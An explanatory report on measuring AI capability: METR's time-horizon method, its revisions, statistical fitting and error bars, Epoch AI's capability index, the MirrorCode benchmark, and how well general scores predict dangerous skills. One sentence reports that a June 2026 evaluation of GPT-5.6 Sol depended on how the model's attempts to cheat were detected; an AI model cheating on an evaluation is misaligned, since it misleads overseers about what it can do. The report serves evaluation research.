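METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. For this version, METR removed 15 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the other 26.

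METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

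The figures predate a correction to the fitting method on 3 March 2026, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. METR also switched to new software for running the tests, but attributes only a small share of the changes to the switch.

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak reassurance because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them.

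METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It attributes the shift to having no rigid criteria for selecting tasks when it updated the pool. Kwa and colleagues had found that tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models. The results could be explained if the new short tasks were harder for models than the old ones of the same length, while the new long tasks were easier. If the new tasks had been harder at every length, all the horizons would have fallen and the doubling time might have stayed the same.

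The new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only weak reassurance. The interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the original 170 tasks remained in the suite, some in revised form. With that much overlap, the two estimates should have been closer than the interval suggests. For one version of GPT-4, the new estimate of 3.6 minutes fell outside the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

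METR considers the new suite an improvement, and the added long tasks did make the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate under version 1.0 to 2.3 times under version 1.1. Anyone revising a suite should re-run old models and publish both sets of results, as METR did. They should also fix the selection rule before seeing which tasks pass, which METR had not done.

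### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and they come almost entirely from software and research. Kwa and colleagues list several other ways they are easier than real work. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few penalise a single mistake, and the environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. Someone breaking into a real computer network would face defenders who respond, and one error might reveal the attack.

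Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The suite may therefore be a better guide to how fast models are improving than to what they can do in a real setting.

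The choice of field matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using data from around March 2025. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model operates a computer through its screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a software horizon of 100 minutes would have a visual computer use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

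The measurement of this gap is now old and was never precise. METR mostly had public scores, and where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success fell with task length as it does in METR's own suite. Poor tools may explain part of the gap, since the paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Where tools are the problem, a better scaffold could close much of the gap without changing the model.

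In some fields, length is a poor measure of difficulty. METR found that models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, and that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. It recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases. An evaluator should therefore check that models fail more often on longer tasks before calculating a horizon.

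Human baselines for dangerous capabilities were still missing in 2025. METR listed CVE-Bench, which covers exploiting software flaws, and ProtocolQA, which covers laboratory protocols, among the benchmarks for which it still wanted them.

### The shortage of long tasks

Critics have objected most strongly to the small number of long tasks. Strong models succeed at nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of the task length at which a strong model succeeds half the time depends on the few long ones. Most of those long tasks have no measured human time.

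Kwa replied to part of this in his January 2026 note. Random errors in task lengths made little difference in METR's sensitivity analysis. He argued that even an error that grew with length would barely change the long-run doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000. But he passed on a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

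A rough calculation supports both points. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the long tasks took people half as long as METR thinks, the horizons estimated for the strongest models would be double their true values, and one of the 13 doublings would be false. But from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon in version 1.1 rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is about 6.5 doublings, so one false doubling matters much more over that period. The objection therefore does little to weaken the long-run trend, but it does cast doubt on the recent acceleration and on the figure for any single strong model.

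The other reply is METR's explanation that building tasks and timing people on them were both very expensive, so the team did only as much as it needed to establish the trend. That was reasonable for a study of progress since 2019, but it left the suite with few tasks hard enough to measure more capable models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

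More money would not solve the whole problem, because most work that takes people months involves collaboration, and METR's suite has no tasks in which an agent and a person take turns. Kwa notes it is therefore unclear what a horizon of several years would mean.

### MirrorCode's attempt to raise the ceiling

Epoch AI and METR took a different approach with MirrorCode, which Epoch AI launched in late June 2026. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. Epoch AI then compares the outputs of the two programs on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the model has never seen. A solution counts only if every output matches exactly.

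With this design, long tasks take much less work to create. The original program supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write them by hand, and a larger program makes a harder task. Tom Adamczewski, MirrorCode's main developer, said in Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the approach could in principle extend from simple utilities to programs with tens of millions of lines. The largest of the 25 programs have roughly 100,000 lines.

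Long tasks also need large budgets. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* observes that many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per attempt, even for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so the model did not strictly pass.

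In July 2026, models could still improve substantially on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave the best score as 56%, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that every model failed on the most complex programs. This headroom may not last. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the developers' estimate that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and Adamczewski said models had already saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

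MirrorCode gets this room by using estimated human times instead of measured ones. Adamczewski called his own time estimates guesses with no data behind them, and a range of 2 to 17 weeks is too wide to support a precise horizon. Another weakness is that most of the programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI keeps only three of the 25 private. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they apparently had memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, but it cannot rule out that memorisation helped.

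MirrorCode's tasks are also unusually well defined. A model can check its work against the original program at any time, and the criteria for finishing are exact. Someone attacking an unfamiliar network has no such reference, so a high score is better evidence that a model can sustain weeks of precisely specified programming than that it could carry out an attack of the same length.

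## Turning many results into one score, with its error

A full run of METR's suite produces about 1,800 passes and failures for a single model. The simplest summary, the percentage of attempts passed, depends on the mix of tasks and would rise if METR added twenty easy ones. METR and Epoch AI both avoid this by putting models and tests on the same scale of difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, so its score is in minutes or hours, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' own results, so its score has no natural unit.

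### METR's model of success

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the task's length, meaning the time skilled people need for it.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
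- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and log is the natural logarithm.

METR knows the task length t before fitting and estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the difference between their logarithms is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from five hours to ten.

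To find h and β, METR looks for the values that make the observed results most likely. A model typically gets eight attempts at each task. If S is the share of those attempts that it passes, METR maximises this sum over all tasks:

Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

Each term is largest when the predicted p equals S, and confident mistakes lower it sharply. If a model passes 90% of its attempts at a task, a prediction of 99.9% gets about twice the penalty of a prediction of 90%.

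The weight w stops groups of similar tasks from dominating the result. METR's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. The tasks in a family of 16 each get a weight of 1/4, so together they count as much as four unrelated tasks. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. METR's March 2026 study found that dropping the weights changes horizons by less than 10%.

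### From two horizons to a prediction

The same formula, rearranged, gives the task length at which a model succeeds with any chosen probability p:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% chance, the bracket is 1/4. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, both on the original suite. These two figures are enough to find the slope:

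26 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137/26) = 1.386 ÷ 1.662 ≈ 0.83

GPT-5's predicted success on a one-hour task is then:

p = σ(0.83 × ln(137/60)) = σ(0.69) ≈ 0.67

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of about 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, and the same calculation gives it a predicted success rate of 69% on a one-hour task. Its 50% horizon is 18% longer than GPT-5's, but its predicted success rate on the one-hour task is only about 3 percentage points higher.

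The 67% is an average over tasks of that length, and the success rate on most individual tasks may be far from it. According to METR's page of current estimates, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone interested in a particular task therefore learns less from the horizon than the percentage suggests, because the model may complete that task every time or never.

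The 80% horizon also adds less information than it seems to. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit a model's results on short and long tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve can flatten, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task.

Horizons at higher levels of reliability can't be measured with these tasks. The formula would give GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 33 seconds, but this figure is meaningless. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could succeed on 99% of the tasks.

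### How METR calculates its error bars

METR's intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates error by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For each model, METR does the following:

1. Draw task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks in the same way within each family, and attempts within each task.
3. Recalculate the weights and fit h and β again.
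4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

The whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 fits. METR (2026) reports that, on the revised suite, it gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, was 12 hours, with a much wider interval from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

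The interval extends so far upward because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so any horizon beyond that is an extrapolation. An evaluator worried about understating a model's ability should treat the 66 hours as a sign that the suite could not set an upper limit.

Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and since both models attempted the same tasks, they share much of the error. When METR removed 7 tasks that seemed broken or ambiguous, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

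METR calculates its published intervals for each model independently, which hides this shared error. To compare two models, an evaluator should draw one random set of tasks, re-estimate both models' horizons on it, record the ratio, and repeat. Even then, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### How Epoch AI puts 179 models on one scale

Epoch AI's formula has the same shape as METR's:

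score = σ(α(C − D))

The model's capability C replaces log h, and the benchmark's difficulty D replaces log t. Nobody has timed people on these benchmarks, so D has to be estimated in the fit. Epoch AI also gives each benchmark its own slope, α, whereas METR gives each model its own. A benchmark with questions of very similar difficulty has a large α, because a model that can answer one needs only slightly more capability to answer nearly all of them.

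A model that has taken two benchmarks shows how much harder one is than the other, and this makes it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose three models have taken three benchmarks, each with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Middle benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| Q | not tested | 73% | 50% |
| R | not tested | not tested | 73% |

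If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, P's capability is 2, because P scores 88% on it and σ(2) is 88%. P scores 27% on the middle benchmark, and σ(−1) is 27%, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Q scores 73% on the middle benchmark, and σ(1) is 73%, so Q's capability is 4. Q scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its difficulty is also 4. R scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so R's capability is 5. R is therefore three units more capable than P, although they never took the same benchmark.

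Real results do not agree this neatly. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores, which cover only 19% of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. From these they had to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They used least squares, which finds the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty on extreme values. The minimum of four results per model helps, because a model with fewer gives little information about how the benchmarks compare.

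**The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary.** The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each predicted score the same. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. They cannot determine the size of a unit either, because halving every capability and difficulty and doubling every slope would also leave the predictions the same.

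Ho and colleagues settled both questions by using WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, as the reference, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, the formula therefore predicts a WinoGrande score of σ(2.65), or 93%. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's public index, which is a stretched and shifted version of this scale.

Percentages of an index value are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is 2.5% higher than Sol's, but that does not make Astra 2.5% more capable, since a different zero would change the percentage. The gap between Astra and Sol is twice the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 on any version of the scale.

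Rates of progress can also be compared, because dividing one by another cancels the unit. METR made this comparison in a November 2026 report on Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

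An apparent acceleration needs support from other evidence. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. But when they tested their detection method on artificial data that contained no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Errors in the index

Unlike METR's error bars, those in Ho and colleagues' paper show how far one model's estimated capability could move before the fit to all the data became 5% worse. They indicate how tightly the existing scores constrain the estimate, but not how much it would change with a different set of benchmarks.

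The choice of benchmarks can affect the score in arbitrary ways. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing any questions or answers. METR's family weights reduce a similar problem, but Ho and colleagues' method has no equivalent. A suite with six mathematics benchmarks and one on biology would mostly measure mathematics.

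Some scores are also less reliable than others. Many results come from outside Epoch AI, and models may have been tested with different scaffolds on the same benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and reduces this bias by running its own tests and using scores from independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

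### Converting the index into hours

Ho and colleagues looked for a link between their capability scores and METR's horizons to make the scores easier to interpret. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random 60% or so of the models for which they had both figures, and kept the rest to check it. The result was:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, this gives exp(5.20), or about 181. The unit must be minutes, because the formula gives 3.8 for GPT-4 (C = 1.60), and METR had measured GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes. If the unit were seconds or hours, the formula's result would be wrong by a factor of about 40 or more.

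GPT-5's converted horizon is therefore about three hours. The same calculation for four other models shows how accurate the conversion is:

| Model | Capability C | Converted horizon, minutes | METR, original suite | METR, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
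| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The original suite is the fairer comparison, because METR published the revised one after Ho and colleagues had fitted their line. On the original suite, the conversion gives a value 31% too high for GPT-5 and half the measured value for Claude Opus 4. The conversion is too low for both Claude models, which fits Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models tend to be stronger at coding than their general scores suggest, since METR's tasks are mostly about software.

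Across all the models, the line accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But the horizons in the table alone range from a few minutes to more than two hours. A line can fit such a wide range well and still miss individual models by a factor of two. The conversion is also sensitive to small errors in C. An error of 0.1 changes the converted horizon by 45%, and Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another.

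The conversion is good enough for a rough guess at the horizon of a model METR has not tested. It should not replace a direct measurement, especially if a decision depends on whether the horizon is two hours or four.

### How analysis choices move one model's result

In a March 2026 study, METR examined how much its results depend on the method of analysis. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest measured horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to the assumptions behind the curve.

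The study followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software, which until 3 March 2026 had subtracted a penalty based on β² while fitting the curve. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to prevent extreme estimates, but METR had no good reason to prefer shallow slopes. The penalty made every curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of strong models and lowers that of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results fix the upper part of the curve, and a flatter curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's results fix the lower part, so flattening the curve moves the 50% point to a shorter task length. The mistake had therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new models. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

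#### Failures on easy tasks

The choice of curve can also distort the result. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Because the fit heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, a few such failures can flatten the whole curve.

METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Judging by the two horizons, its slope β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

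METR then tried about ten other ways to describe the data. One curve allowed a 0.5% chance of failure even on the easiest task. Other methods used curves that fell more slowly at the ends, modeled failure the way survival studies model death, or averaged success over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the highest 80% horizon was about twice the lowest.

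METR tested which curves predicted best by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting its results from the others. The most accurate version gave all models the same slope, which suggests that METR's practice of estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Using the common slope also shortens the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

#### Public and private tasks

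METR has published the instructions and solutions for about 15% of its tasks. These include all 5 RE-Bench tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and 1 of the 66 shortest tasks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it reduces the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR prefers the explanation that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimising programs and other systems, which the RE-Bench tasks require. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 had success rates of 86–100%, up from 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

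METR's explanation is plausible, although it relies partly on the developer's account. If the explanation is right, the shorter horizon is no more correct than the longer one, because it leaves out work the model can do. The result still shows that a handful of tasks can add nearly five hours to a horizon.

#### Errors in task lengths

METR's formula treats each task's length as exact, but the lengths are quite uncertain. By comparing different people's times on the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the true length. Where METR relies on estimates, 80% fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could easily have a true length anywhere from 3 to 48 hours.

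Averaging reduces the error where METR has completion times from several successful attempts at a task. With four, the error shrinks from a factor of three to a factor of less than two. But most of the longest tasks have only an estimated time.

Errors in METR's estimates of task length do not cancel out at the top of the range. Some tasks are among the longest in the suite only because METR overestimated their length. When a strong model passes them, it gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed, and its 50% horizon comes out too high.

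METR tried two corrections:

- **Capping the lengths.** METR treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some remained above 8 hours. Greatly exaggerated task lengths are therefore not the only reason for the long horizons.
- **Adding more noise.** METR added random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon without any errors. This technique, called SIMEX, reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes.

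The second correction is speculative because it extrapolates a trend to a region with no data. When METR doubled the noise, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. METR thinks the true reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Errors in task lengths did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

The table brings together the results for Opus 4.6. The values marked "about" follow from percentages in the study.

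| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Curve with a 0.5% failure rate on the easiest tasks | about 11 h | about 1 h 15 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
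| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

### Why the choice of tasks matters more

METR concludes that its choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these analysis decisions. It has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so there are few at any given length, and they differ in subject and messiness. If most of the tasks of around four hours happen to be optimisation problems, a model that is good at optimisation will seem to have a long horizon.

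The size of the effects supports METR. Alternative curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, whereas resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit is more than five times the central estimate. The largest change in the table, the fall to 7 hours 11 minutes, also came from removing tasks rather than changing the formula.

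*How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique of earlier results, similarly notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range. Since their topics were public, a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

However, METR's argument is weakened because most reasonable changes to the analysis push recent 50% horizons down, whereas resampling moves them up or down at random. METR says that these changes generally leave the result within the error bars, but when combined they only just do. With private tasks only and an adjustment for errors in task lengths, the methods METR tried give 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, close to the interval's lower limit of about 5 hours. The study therefore gives more reason to think Opus 4.6's horizon was below 12 hours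 than above it.

### What the error bars leave out

METR's error bars include the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite, but not from the choice of curve or errors in task lengths. They also rest on the assumption that the people METR timed were a fair standard of comparison.

Witkin criticises the last assumption in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. Resampling tasks would not reveal this problem. It matters more for claims that a model can do 12 hours of human work than for claims about how fast horizons are doubling, because people who were equally slow on all tasks would lengthen every horizon without changing the growth rate much.

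The error bars also don't account for the effects of changing the test set-up. When METR ran the original tasks with new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and METR found that the model's task scores were significantly lower. How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) found that the result of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and handled the model's attempts to cheat.

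Finally, the error bars apply only to the kinds of work in the suite. Even if they were very narrow, a model's horizon for other work, such as laboratory work, could be many times shorter or longer.

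## Testing how well a general score predicts a particular skill

A general score helps predict an untested skill only if models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others. Researchers check this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed.

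Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in this way and found that they mostly rank models similarly, with a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

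Epoch AI also compared the benchmarks with its capability index. The median correlation was 0.90, but this is partly circular because the index includes the benchmarks' scores. The lowest was 0.46, so the index poorly predicts scores on at least one of the benchmarks it includes.

### How often a general score would mislead

Suppose general ability and a particular skill are both normally distributed across models, with a correlation of 0.68. Models with average general ability will have average skill as a group, but their individual skill levels will still differ. The standard deviation of skill among them will be √(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.733 times the standard deviation among all models.

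To be one full standard deviation above average in the skill, such a model has to be 1 ÷ 0.733 = 1.36 of these smaller units above what its general ability predicts. In a normal distribution, about 9% of cases lie that far above the middle. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation | Example | Chance that a generally average model is at least one standard deviation above average in the skill |
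|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated skills | 16% |
| 0.46 | Capability index and the benchmark it matches worst | 13% |
| 0.68 | Two benchmarks of different types | 9% |
| 0.79 | Two benchmarks of the same type | 5% |
| 0.90 | Capability index and a typical benchmark | 1% |

A 9% risk may be acceptable when choosing a model for office work, but it is high when deciding that a model needs no danger test. The risk also grows with the number of skills that matter. If a model's deviations on Shevlane and colleagues' nine dangerous capabilities were independent, the chance of at least one such surprise would be about 56%. The deviations are probably related, which would put the chance between 9% and 56%.

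However, the 0.68 figure is for pairs of benchmarks, and an average of many benchmarks should measure general ability better than any one of them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this using July 2026 results from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. The data covered 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that require tools. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the average of the other eleven.

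The average accounted for 77% of the variation in the missing scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. At that correlation, the chance of a surprise falls to about 2%. But many dangerous skills would be harder to predict. The eleven remaining benchmarks always included three others on professional work, and Zhu did not try leaving out all four at once. A suite without laboratory tasks has no similar benchmarks from which to predict laboratory skill.

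### Why comparing old and new models inflates the figures

Models have improved at almost everything over time, so a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. If a comparison includes models from both years, scores on different benchmarks will correlate even if the benchmarks measure unrelated skills.

For example, suppose that chemistry skill and programming skill are unrelated among models released in the same month, but both rise steadily over the years. If this rise accounts for two-thirds of the variation in each skill, their correlation across the whole period will be 0.67, close to the figure Epoch AI found for benchmarks of different types. But programming scores would not help predict which of the models released in a given month are better at chemistry.

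Epoch AI acknowledges that comparing models released over a long period tends to produce high correlations. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other tests can be lower.

This effect explains only part of the agreement. In Zhu's test, the average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the professional-work benchmarks, while release timing and model scale alone accounted for 46%.

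Model size can inflate correlations in the same way. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores was probably a proxy for size. According to Zhu, removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. At a correlation of 0.48, a model that is average for its size has about a 13% chance of being at least one standard deviation above its peers in a particular skill. Kearns also found that a method that separates size from ability better predicted results on unfamiliar tests.

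An evaluator deciding between current models should therefore use correlations from models released at about the same time. Zhu gives similar advice to buyers.

### What principal component analysis shows

Correlations among dozens of benchmarks can be hard to interpret. Principal component analysis simplifies them by combining the benchmarks into a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component accounts for most of the variation, one number per model summarizes the whole table of scores well.

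In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variation. The largest weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model scores high on this component by doing well across the board. Other datasets give larger shares:

- Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found 71% for 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using a related method called factor analysis.
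- Zhu found 79% for the 96 configurations on 12 benchmarks.

These shares are less independent of the correlations than they may seem. If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share must be:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average correlation in Zhu's data was 0.79, so for 12 benchmarks the formula gives a first component that explains 81% of the variance, compared with a measured 79%. In Ren and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.675, and the formula gives 70%, compared with a measured 71%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks are highly correlated. A wide range of release dates also inflates it.

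Zhu tried to remove that influence by adjusting for release date. In a factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks share before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. The 95% interval for this change ran from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, which was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

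This result is somewhat uncertain. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are. None of the models listed at either end is newer than GPT-5, so the pattern may also have changed.

Even a small second component can improve prediction. Zhu's four professional-work benchmarks did not form a separate group by the standard statistical rule, but using three factors instead of one average raised the share of variation Zhu could predict from 77% to 81%. The gain appeared only with linear methods and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu recommends that benchmark builders both look for a separate factor and try to predict the new scores from existing ones. The same two checks could help an evaluator decide whether a danger test adds anything to a general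 score.

### One ability or many trained together

There are two ways to explain why a single number summarises so much. Epoch AI calls them "deep" and "contingent".

The deep explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at all of them. The contingent explanation is that the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but they rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers train for all of them at once.

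Benchmark scores could look almost the same under either explanation, but the risks differ. If the deep explanation is right, dangerous skills will improve with the general score even if nobody trains for them. If the contingent one is right, dangerous skills may lag far behind the general score. Someone could also train a model for one dangerous skill without raising its general score much.

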